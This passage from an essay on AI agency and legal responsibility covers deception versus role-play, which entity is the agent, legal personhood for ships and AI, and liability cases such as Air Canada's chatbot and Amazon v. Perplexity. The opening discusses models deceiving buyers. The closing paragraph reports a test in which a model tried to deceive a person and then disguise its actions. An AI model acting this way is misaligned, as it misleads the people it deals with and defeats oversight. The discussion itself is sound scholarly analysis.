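Deception falls somewhere in between, because it involves both a skill and an aim. Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that the risks of AI depend partly on whether language models really are deceptive or only tend to play deceptive agents. One reason might be that a model that is only playing a role should stop deceiving when the role ends. A model that misleads a buyer only because the advertisement reads like the start of a story about a crook should stop if the advertisement is reworded, whereas a model with an aim that deception serves should try again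 in other settings. Researchers would look for that persistence in the same way as they look for evidence of any other goal.

### A library or a librarian?

People who deny that language models have beliefs and desires need another way to explain what the models do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls the models a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald name this idea bibliotechnism, develop it, and then present a problem for it.

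They give the example of a page about Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even if nobody intends it to, because the copy is causally linked to a page that a person wrote. It is harder to explain how a new sentence can have a meaning when it isn't copied from an original.

Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that picks words at random from a library. By luck, it might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would have a meaning, but the sentence would have no more meaning than wind-blown sand that happened to form the same shape. They then imagine a program that takes this sentence from a book and swaps in another name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false and may never have been written before, but it has a meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Language models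 seem to do this on a much larger scale. They produce text that makes sense when they are trained on such text, and would produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish.

Although bibliotechnism can account for new sentences, new names may be a problem for it. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for them and describe their life. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody in the training text ever called him Marion Starlight, the name can't have inherited its reference from that text. In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, then names and describes its parts. Nobody could have written about those parts beforehand, because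 they didn't exist.

On the usual theory, introducing a name takes an intention to use it for something. If models have intentions, the puzzle disappears. If they don't, the reference has to come from somebody else, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **People who rated the model's answers during training.** Models without this stage would probably manage the task well enough too, and their names would seem just as meaningful.
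- **The model's creators.** One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if "Marion Starlight" referred to Robespierre only in the first team's model.
- **The user who wrote the prompt.** The same prompt could come from a random generator, and the name would still seem to refer.
- **The reader.** They think this is the best option. But if a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before wet days, we could learn about the weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be a word.

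The reply about creators seems the weakest of these. A digital camera gives each new picture a name such as IMG_0412, which refers to something that didn't exist a second earlier. The camera has no intentions, so the reference must come from a decision its designers made once, for all future pictures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a similar account of language models, based on the intentions behind their design. It also isn't so odd that the same object can mean something in one setting and nothing in another, since a lantern in a church tower may be a signal to the rebels or just a light to read by.

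Bibliotechnists can also deny that the invented names refer to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would do so, since they think all of a model's outputs are meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with denying it for the new names alone. They claim only that the puzzle is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions in Dennett's undemanding sense. They take this to require that explanations in terms of these attitudes are accurate, cover many different circumstances and are easy to use. ELIZA fails this test, even if it fools someone for an hour, because treating it as a table of stock replies predicts its mistakes better.

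How an AI agent uses a name may be better evidence of agency than the name itself. Suppose the system selling the bicycle labels one person "the Tuesday buyer" in its notes. When she cancels, it doesn't send her the address and writes to the next person on the list instead. If we suppose that the system believes the Tuesday buyer has dropped out and wants to find another, we can predict this behaviour without knowing how it will word its messages. By contrast, a camera never does anything with the name IMG_0412, and a library doesn't change its plans when a reader fails to turn up.

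### Which thing would be the agent?

If the bicycle sale involves an agent, it's not obvious what that agent is. It could be the weights, the running conversation, the persona that signs the messages, the model together with its scaffold, or a group of instances (separate runs of the same model) that share the work.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, tries to identify what a user is talking to. To avoid claiming that it has a mind, he says it has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his admission that very simple systems have these too, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map.

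According to Congdon, Chalmers goes through four candidates. The model is a set of numbers, which can't do anything until a computer runs them. A particular machine doesn't qualify because it handles many conversations at once, and a single conversation can move between machines. A "virtual instance", one running copy of the model spread over several machines, fails because the company can switch models partway through a conversation without the user seeming to lose her conversation partner. That leaves what Chalmers calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation history from the one before.

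An example in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a further reason not to choose the weights. A base model, which has had only the first stage of training, continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To produce this, the model has to keep track of what both of them want. If the weights were an agent that had the desires its text expresses, they would want Linda to get the job and also want her not to.

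Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also reject the search for one set of beliefs and desires behind a whole model. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, a writer who appears to be Goldstein suggests that this search makes talk of personas and role play so attractive. People see a model behave differently in different conversations and conclude that it must be playing parts. If each conversation is roughly a separate agent, a possibility that Goldstein and Levinstein also raised, there is no need to assume that a single agent is playing them all.

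This seems right about goals that come from a user's request, but some tendencies appear in many conversations. Congdon mentions that several Claude models support animal welfare. *On the functional self of LLMs* reports that models give different answers about their goals and values when they respond in a format that their later training didn't cover, which suggests that there is more to them than the polite assistant. The weights can carry dispositions that many agents have in common without being an agent themselves.

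*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the persona as a candidate. It compares a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which players create characters by talking to one another. On this account, a character really has a mind, which emerges from the exchange between the model and the user and isn't inside the network. That is easier to accept for a long conversation than for the bicycle sale, where the user said one sentence and went out. The buyers could take her place, but then each would presumably help create a different character, and none of these characters would be responsible for choosing between the buyers.

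The scaffold keeps the notes, the list of offers and the tool that accepts payment, and the choice between buyers depends on all three. So if we want to explain how the bicycle got sold, the model with its scaffold is a better candidate for the agent than the model or the persona alone. Chalmers's thread is similar, but a scaffold can also carry notes between conversations. If the system starts a second instance to check prices and a third to answer messages, the group might be the agent instead, as a company can be. That would depend on whether the instances share a record and settle their disagreements, since three instances that each accepted a different buyer's offer would not be acting as one seller.

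### When an instruction changes the character

After an hour, the woman comes home. So far the system has signed its messages as Robin, who is friendly and apologetic. She tells it, "From now on, be Victor, a hard-nosed dealer who never apologises."

| Candidate | What her instruction changes |
|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing |
| The running conversation | Its record gets longer, and later messages sound different |
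| The persona | Victor replaces Robin |
| The model with its scaffold | One line in the context. The tools, the notes and the lowest price stay the same |
| A group of instances | Only the instances that receive the instruction |

It would be more natural to say that the seller has changed its manner than that one agent, Robin, has gone and another, Victor, has taken over its half-finished sale. Victor knows what Robin told the buyers and still won't go below €150. The same aim explains what the system did before and after the change.

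Some instructions change much more. Congdon points out that if he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly". A user can also tell it to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, which he compares to a lobotomy. He asks whether this is still the same conversation partner, and doubts that "belief" is a useful word for something a single prompt can reverse.

But an instruction can reverse what someone says without changing what she believes. An actress playing a woman who thinks the theatre is empty will still run if a fire breaks out in the stalls. So when a villain appears, we can look for something that continues behind the role. Suppose a buyer tells Victor that the brakes failed on her test ride and she has hurt her head. If the reply drops the tough act and tells her to get medical help, something else was playing Victor. If it offers her ten euros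 off, there seems to be nothing behind the role.

Chalmers draws a similar distinction for the default character. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes an online exchange in which he wrote that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, replied with a transcript in which the model writes John F. Kennedy's lines and gives 1917 as his year of birth. Saying that the model realizes Kennedy would be odd, but the same process produces his lines and the assistant's.

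Some evidence suggests that the difference is one of degree. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told the model Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge and then asked who it was. It kept its assistant persona, introducing itself as "Judge LawBot, an AI designed to emulate the role of a judge" and warning that it couldn't give real legal advice. It answered "I am Judgement" after the researchers pushed the numbers inside the network away from the assistant persona.

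The same instruction can produce either an assistant who plays a judge or a character with no assistant behind it, depending on the state of the network. The name at the bottom of a message is very little evidence of which one we have, so we would have to check what carries over, such as the lowest price, the promises to buyers and the response to an injured cyclist.

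## Is an AI agent like a ship?

A ship can be the defendant in a lawsuit, and lawyers cite such cases when they ask whether an AI system could be a legal person. A ship on autopilot can hold its course with nobody at the wheel, which raises the question of whether correcting errors is enough for having a purpose. A ship can also keep its identity after carpenters have replaced all its planks. This suggests a way to think about an assistant that keeps its name while its developer changes the model behind it.

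### Suing a ship

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the defendant was a sailing ship. It had left New York in June 1840 on an ordinary trading voyage, with a cannon on board. Over the next few weeks, its captain, Joseph Nunez, stopped other ships and fired at several of them, and he and his men took small amounts of money and property. An American warship seized the *Malek Adhel* in Brazil. The government admitted that the owners had not authorised any of this.

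The owners lost the ship anyway, because an 1819 law against piracy allowed courts to condemn any vessel from which such an attack came. Justice Joseph Story explained that the law treated the vessel as the offender, whatever its owner had done, because this was the only adequate way to suppress such wrongs or compensate the victims. He quoted an earlier judgment by Chief Justice John Marshall, who conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence" but said the crew animates a ship and the master speaks for it. The owners got their cargo back, since the 1819 law didn't mention cargo and Nunez's plunder was petty.

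Lawyers call a case of this kind an action *in rem*, meaning "against a thing". According to the U.S. Marshals Service, the action enforces a maritime lien, a right against a particular ship that can arise from unpaid wages, repairs or a collision. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Supplemental Admiralty Rules* require a judge to review most complaints before the clerk issues a warrant. A marshal then arrests the ship, which normally gives the court its power over the case. The owner can defend the ship in court. If the claimant wins and nobody pays, the court sells the ship and puts the proceeds toward the claim. Claimants often sue the owner personally as well.

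In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes showed how suing a ship differs from suing its owner. If an owner leases out a ship and the lessee's captain carelessly hits another vessel, the victims can have the ship sold, even though the owner has done nothing wrong and employs nobody on board. But if a stable hires out a horse and wagon and the customer runs someone down, the victim can't take the horse and wagon.

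Holmes traced the rule about ships to an old desire for revenge on the offending thing. The rule in Exodus about the goring ox also requires people to stone the animal, and medieval English law confiscated swords and carts that had killed. People found it easiest to think this way about things that moved, and Holmes called a ship "the most living of inanimate things". He thought the rule had survived partly for the more practical reason that a foreign owner may be out of reach while his ship is in the harbour. Holmes considered it a dramatic way of speaking to say that the ship has to pay, when a court is selling one person's property to pay for what another person did. In 1997 the House of Lords similarly held that an action against a ship counts as one against its owners under a rule that stops claimants from suing the same party twice.

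The *Malek Adhel* case doesn't help us decide whether an AI agent acts. The ship's captain, Nunez, did act, and the law attached the consequences to the ship. If an AI agent running an online shop cheats its customers without anyone's knowledge, we want to know whether the software is more like the captain or the ship, but Marshall's reasoning applies only after we have identified who acted.

The procedure for seizing a ship would also be hard to apply to an AI agent. A ship is valuable and can be in only one harbour at a time. A model's weights may be on thousands of machines, and a marshal who seized one copy would not stop the others or raise much money by selling it. A court might do better to seize the account that an AI agent trades with.

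### From ships to trees to software

In "Should Trees Have Standing?" (1972), the legal scholar Christopher Stone argued that forests and rivers could have legal rights. Standing is the right to bring a case to court. Under his proposal, a guardian would sue on a river's behalf, the court would count the damage to the river itself, and any compensation would go towards restoring it. Stone pointed out that the law already gave rights to trusts, companies and ships. Justice William Douglas used the same comparison that year in his dissent from a Supreme Court decision about a ski resort in a Californian valley. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two people to speak for it.

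None of this requires anyone to believe that a river acts on purpose. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI, emphasises that Stone saw legal personhood as something people construct, and that he wanted to use it to change how they value nature.

Lawrence Solum took up Stone's approach in "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992) and asked whether an AI could be a trustee, who manages money for someone else's benefit. He imagined a program that at first only advises a human trustee. Later the human routinely follows its advice, and eventually someone sets up a trust without a human trustee. One objection is that a program couldn't pay for its mistakes, but Solum replied that it could be insured. He also considered whether an AI could claim constitutional rights. He didn't think the example of companies showed that it could, because companies still depend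 on the rights and property of human beings. But he allowed that judges might become less sceptical if people dealt every day with AI systems that showed complex, humanlike intentionality.

*Tool or Colleague?* contrasts Stone with later writers who argue from how AI behaves. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, for instance, say that if the law can treat children, ships and companies as persons, nothing prevents it from doing the same for artificial agents. They are right, but this also means that legal personhood is no evidence of agency. A parliament could make a coding agent a legal person without learning anything new about how it works. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, a status that the law can give to anything, from legal agency, the ability to change rights and duties by acting. A newborn baby, for example, is a legal person but can't sign a contract.

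Denying something legal personhood isn't evidence that it lacks agency either. American law once treated enslaved people as property but also punished them for crimes, which makes sense only if they were agents.

Unlike a river, Solum's trustee has to make decisions, so a legislature that let an AI system manage a trust would presumably do so because the system could choose investments sensibly. The evidence of agency would then be how the system chose investments rather than its legal status, and that evidence would be just as good if the legislature had refused.

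### Laws and proposals in 2026

Darling rejected the idea of making robots liable, which the European Parliament took up in a resolution in February 2017. The resolution recommended considering whether the most sophisticated robots should become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Hundreds of experts signed an open letter against the idea, and later EU proposals left it out.

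At least four American states have since explicitly prohibited personhood for AI, according to Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026). Utah's 2024 law lists AI with plants, bodies of water and the weather, so it also excludes Stone's trees. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) describes a similar bill by Cody Maynard, who says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wants to prevent companies from blaming a self-driving car's software for a crash. A Missouri bill would go further, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). It would declare AI nonsentient, stop it from owning property, marrying or directing a company, and make the owner or user responsible for any harm. Buczek's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield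 criminals from responsibility* (2026) reports a related plan concerning people who use AI to commit crimes.

Legislators can stop people from shifting blame to AI systems without addressing whether those systems are persons. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) summarises a Californian law, in force since January 2026, that prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't deny that an AI system might act autonomously.

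New Jersey legislators introduced a bill in October 2026 that would treat chatbots as consumer products. Giella (2026) explains in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that providers could be strictly liable, like the keeper of a lion. The bill is based on a model law that treats chatbots as products, not people. Calling a chatbot a product doesn't settle whether it acts, since people buy and sell dogs, which do act.

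Hoel and Aguirre say that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself, which they think would in practice give the agent a company's rights. They distinguish natural persons, who deserve rights because of what they are, from juristic persons, such as companies, which have some of the same rights for convenience. The idea of a juristic person goes back at least to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV held that a monastery could have rights although it had no soul. Hoel and Aguirre oppose both kinds of personhood for AI, and fear that even juristic personhood would lead to further rights and eventually disempower humans.

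Claudio Zucca raises a more immediate objection about who would pay for harm. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats AI personhood as a form of limited liability. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them and leave little money in each. If they all ran on the same model, a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Maritime law long allowed some shipowners to settle claims by giving up the ship, however great the damage. This gave victims some protection because a ship was worth something, but an AI entity with an empty account would leave them with nothing to sell.

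### Does an autopilot have a purpose?

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to explain purpose without mentioning minds. Wiener later named the field that grew out of this work cybernetics, after the Greek word for steersman.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock runs, but not towards any such condition. A gun has a use, but it does nothing to correct a bad shot. A homing torpedo, however, keeps correcting its course using signals from the target. The paper calls this negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal produces a change that reduces the gap. Some feedback also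 involves prediction, as when a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

A ship's autopilot works by negative feedback. A simple version follows the rule

rudder angle = *K*₁ × *e* − *K*₂ × *r*

where *e* is how many degrees the ship still has to turn to be on course, and *r* is how fast it is already turning that way, in degrees per second. Let *K*₁ be 1 and *K*₂ be 8. If the wind pushes the ship 6° off course, the rudder moves 6° to bring it back. Once only 2° remain and the ship is turning at half a degree per second, the rule gives 2 − 4 = −2. The rudder now moves 2° the other way, which slows the turn before the ship overshoots.

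The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this account includes too much, since almost anything ends up in some definite relation to something else. A stone that rolls into a pond, for example, reaches the pond. Requiring feedback excludes the stone, but Taylor's other objection, that people pursue things that don't exist, is harder to answer. A captain may search for weeks for an island that a mapmaker invented, and she can't be correcting her course using signals from that island. Taylor concluded that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a suitable belief, as Davidson later said of acting for a reason.

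A defender of the feedback account could say that the goal is a setting inside the machine. The autopilot steers by a stored number, so nothing has to exist at the end of the voyage for it to have a goal. But a goal of this kind is very narrow. If the captain sets a course of 90°, the autopilot will do the same thing whether she is looking for an island or running from a storm.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995 shows how narrow that goal can be. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The navigation system then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. For more than thirty hours, the autopilot corrected every deviation from the planned route that it could detect. The ship then ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the system placed it.

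A failed test is also an error signal for a coding agent. But an error of 6° includes the direction and size of the correction, while a failed test usually doesn't, so the agent has to work out what to change. It can also change what it pays attention to. If the tests keep passing while customers still complain about their tax, it can stop relying on the tests and check the arithmetic on a real receipt. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had no way to compare its supposed position with anything else. The ship's officers did, but they missed the signs, so an agent that has this ability may still not use it.

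A coding agent can even search for something that doesn't exist, as the captain does with his island, which Taylor thought feedback couldn't explain. If the user has misread a receipt and the shop charges tax correctly, the agent may still go through the files looking for a line that adds the tax twice. Unlike the autopilot, the agent gives us this reason to look for a belief and a desire, though the search doesn't prove that it has them.

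*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that feedback explains how a system approaches an active target, but also leaves out which of several possible targets matters now and whether the system should act, ask or wait. AI agents make some of these decisions. For example, one might ask which country's tax rules apply before it edits anything. An AI agent decides much more about how to reach its goal than a ship's autopilot does, though someone else usually chooses the goal.

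### The same assistant with a new model

Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship of Theseus by replacing its planks as they decayed, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes imagined somebody keeping the old planks and reassembling them in the same order. There would then be two ships, each with a claim to be the original.

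Suppose a boatyard uses an AI assistant called Juno to serve customers. The developer then replaces the model, but Juno keeps its name, notes and tools. This is more abrupt than replacing a ship's planks one by one, because all the weights change at once. Hobbes's complication also arises, since the developer can keep running the old model for other businesses, under another name and without the notes.

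Which of the two is the real Juno may depend on why we want to know. A museum that wants wood that Theseus touched should take the old planks, while a harbour master who is owed fees should look for the ship that has been using the harbour. Similarly, the boatyard's customers want whichever system has their bookings, while a researcher studying how the old model handled complaints wants the old weights.

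A commitment could pass to the successor. On Monday, Juno told a customer that the yard would paint her dinghy by Friday for €300. If Juno had the authority to agree to this, the yard owes the customer the job whatever happens to the model. Similarly, a new manager who finds her predecessor's promise in the files has to keep it because the responsibility comes with her position. The new model can take over the commitment in the same way if it finds the note and treats the matter as settled. The yard could test this beforehand by giving the new model the old notes and then offering it a better-paid job for the same Friday. If it drops the dinghy, it has not taken over the commitment, even though it has the notes.

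Blame is harder to pass on. Suppose Juno gave a customer's address to a stranger before the change. John Locke thought people are responsible for the past actions they are conscious of having done. The new model can read "I sent him the address" in the notes, but the new manager can also read her predecessor's diary without becoming guilty of what it describes. Even if the old Juno could deserve blame, the name and notes wouldn't be enough to transfer it.

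What needs correcting also depends on what caused the leak. If it came from a tendency in the old weights, the new model may not have it, and the yard should be more worried about the businesses still using the old model. If it came from a line in the notes such as "Give customers' addresses to anyone who asks", the new Juno will probably do the same thing.

Maritime law can hold a ship liable over time without settling the philosophical question of identity. A maritime lien can survive a sale, so someone who buys a ship in good faith may lose it because of a collision that happened before she owned it. Large ships also have a permanent identification number, which stays the same when the name, flag or owner changes, so an owner can't get rid of a ship's debts by renaming it. Hoel and Aguirre recommend registering AI systems, partly so that nobody can use them to avoid liability. A register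 that recorded only names would be useless in Juno's case. It would have to show which model was running on which date, with which notes and tools, and who was responsible for each.

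## When an AI system acts for a user, whose act is it?

A woman in Oregon tells an AI agent, "Get me a ticket for *Vertigo* tomorrow evening." The cinema has a refundable ordinary seat for $14 and a non-refundable reclining seat for $46. The system buys the reclining seat. The next day she has to work late, so she misses the film and can't get her money back.

The user's instruction specified the film and the evening but not the price. The developer's training gave the model its general tendencies, perhaps including a tendency to favour highly rated seats and to finish a job without asking questions. The developer also set up the scaffold to submit payments without asking her to confirm them. But the system, rather than anyone at the company, chose the seat at this cinema during its run, when the model received the two listings and produced an order for one of them.

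We could check this division by repeating the purchase with one thing changed. If the system buys the $14 seat when she adds "nothing fancy", the gap in her instruction made a difference. If another company's model buys the $14 seat in the same scaffold, the training made a difference. If the same model picks each seat about half the time, the choice depended on the random sampling of tokens, and it would be a stretch to say that the system decided on the expensive one.

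When an AI system buys a ticket for a woman, "she bought a ticket" and "the system bought a ticket" can both be true, so we couldn't determine whose act the purchase was even from a complete list of its causes. The system selected the seat and sent the order. The woman is the buyer in the sense that she owns the ticket and owes the price. If the choice was careless, the developer may owe her compensation.

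### If she had sent a person

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises American case law on people who act for others. Courts often follow it, although it isn't a statute. It describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on behalf of another and under that person's control.

Suppose the woman had sent a human assistant. He would have had actual authority to do whatever he reasonably believed she wanted, given what she had told him and what he knew of her aims. If he knew that she always bought cheap seats, he would probably have had no authority to spend $46. The cinema could still hold her to the purchase if she had led it to believe, reasonably, that he could buy for her. Lawyers call this apparent authority. She could then claim the loss from him. If she found out what he had paid and went to the film anyway, she would have ratified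 the purchase, which makes it count as authorised from the start.

The *Restatement* doesn't extend these rules to software, because both parties must be persons, a category that includes companies. One of its comments treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument, even if neither its designer nor its user expected the malfunction. So the woman probably owes the cinema $46, as she would if she had clicked on the wrong seat herself.

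A user who books cinema tickets through an AI system is worse off than if she had sent a human assistant, because the system is an instrument and can't owe her anything. She would have to claim against the developer, whose terms of use may exclude such claims. A court could reduce this disadvantage by treating the company that runs the system as her agent, much as it might treat a travel agency. The company, as a legal person, would then owe her an agent's duties, including a duty not to take secret commissions from cinemas.

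### Contracts between programs

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. The woman's contract with the cinema is therefore valid even though no human read the order.

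Despite the name, an electronic agent isn't an agent in the *Restatement*'s sense. The official comments call it a tool of the person who uses it. They also say that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, not just automatically, and they leave courts free to interpret the definition in that light.

The Act lets a person cancel a transaction if she made an error in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent and it gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. This rule helps someone who types 11 tickets instead of 1, but it is little help to the woman, who typed nothing wrong and whose own system placed the order. The order may not even have been an error, since some people who ask for a ticket without naming a price would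 like the better seat.

A Singaporean case shows how judges have looked for a human mind behind a program. In 2017 a trading program belonging to the company B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price, after a fault on the exchange, Quoine, had left almost no other offers. Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that what B2C2 knew depended on what its programmer knew, because the program only did what he had written. He had set the extreme price as a precaution, but the majority found that he hadn't been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, and Quoine lost.

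This approach works only if somebody wrote the rule that set the price. No programmer wrote a rule for choosing between a $14 seat and a $46 one. A court would find that the model's developers had nothing in mind about that choice, so it would have to consider something else, such as how carefully they tested the system.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the journey. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

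In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

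The airline's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because Air Canada would normally have been liable for the same advice from an employee at a ticket desk. So the decision is poor evidence that chatbots aren't agents, although people often cite it that way. It better supports the view that a company gains nothing by calling its software an agent. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, because it was a ruling on a small claim.

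### Amazon against Perplexity

Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline. A shopping agent is supposed to act for the customer, but the company that built it may run part of it. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, disagree about whether the customer or the agent's developer is acting.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off its site. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.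 In March 2026 a district judge temporarily banned the Assistant from Amazon. She thought Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address, and argued that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs. Amazon answered that the Assistant, unlike Safari, works autonomously, and that its actions belong to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct it. Neither company claimed that the Assistant was acting on its own behalf.

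On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it was the first federal appeals court to consider whether AI agents that act for users can legally access online platforms. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that "whoever" in the statute means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide who had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. It concluded that the user had, because Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with her computer but never communicated directly with Amazon's. Smith added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution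 for helping Perplexity.

This reasoning depends heavily on whose computer contacts Amazon. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, its machines would contact Amazon, even if the same model chose the same products for the same customer. Smith left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. So the ruling wouldn't settle who should pay for the $46 seat.

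In September the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This argument also treats the customer as the one who acts, since she accepted the conditions that her assistant's visit would breach. It could affect many people, as Meta says more than 10 million had set up Muse by late October and over a quarter of them had used it for shopping (Mint, *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*).

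Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), so the case is still open.

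### Rules for agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions" (2024), worry that such rules could let people escape liability by using AI, if AI systems have no intentions. They propose holding the systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, which courts already apply to people whose thoughts they can't read. In practice, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the systems would have to meet those standards. Ayres and Balkin also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care.

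Under their proposal, a court would ask whether a careful assistant would have spent $46 on a nonrefundable ticket without checking first. The court wouldn't have to decide whether the system intended anything, but it would still have to decide who should have prevented the purchase, because the developer left out a confirmation step and the woman didn't set a limit.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2024) draws on the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies how people get others to work in their interest. The system knew both prices and the refund terms, and the woman didn't. Her vague instruction also gave it discretion, and it might not have acted in her interest, for example if its developer had a deal with the cinema. Employers deal with these problems by rewarding good work, monitoring employees and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well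 for AI agents, which work very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Monitoring every step would also defeat the purpose of delegating, since the woman would have to read all the listings herself.

Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal arrangements, including ways to make AI agents visible to the people who deal with them. Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself is about this kind of visibility. But a shop that can identify AI agents can also shut out an assistant that would have found its customers a better price.

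Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, suggests the simpler precaution of instructing AI agents to pursue their objectives only at a reasonable cost and to check with the user when unsure. We routinely ask the same of people who act for us. This would have saved the woman $46 if the system had noticed that her instruction was ambiguous. But a system confident that she wanted the best seat wouldn't have asked, so a spending limit in the scaffold would be safer.

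### Conduct nobody asked for

The woman had asked for a ticket, but nobody had asked for what the system did in an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. The institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to Fourie's account, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to deceive a person in pursuit of its goal in a cyber-security test, and then tried to make its actions look harmless.

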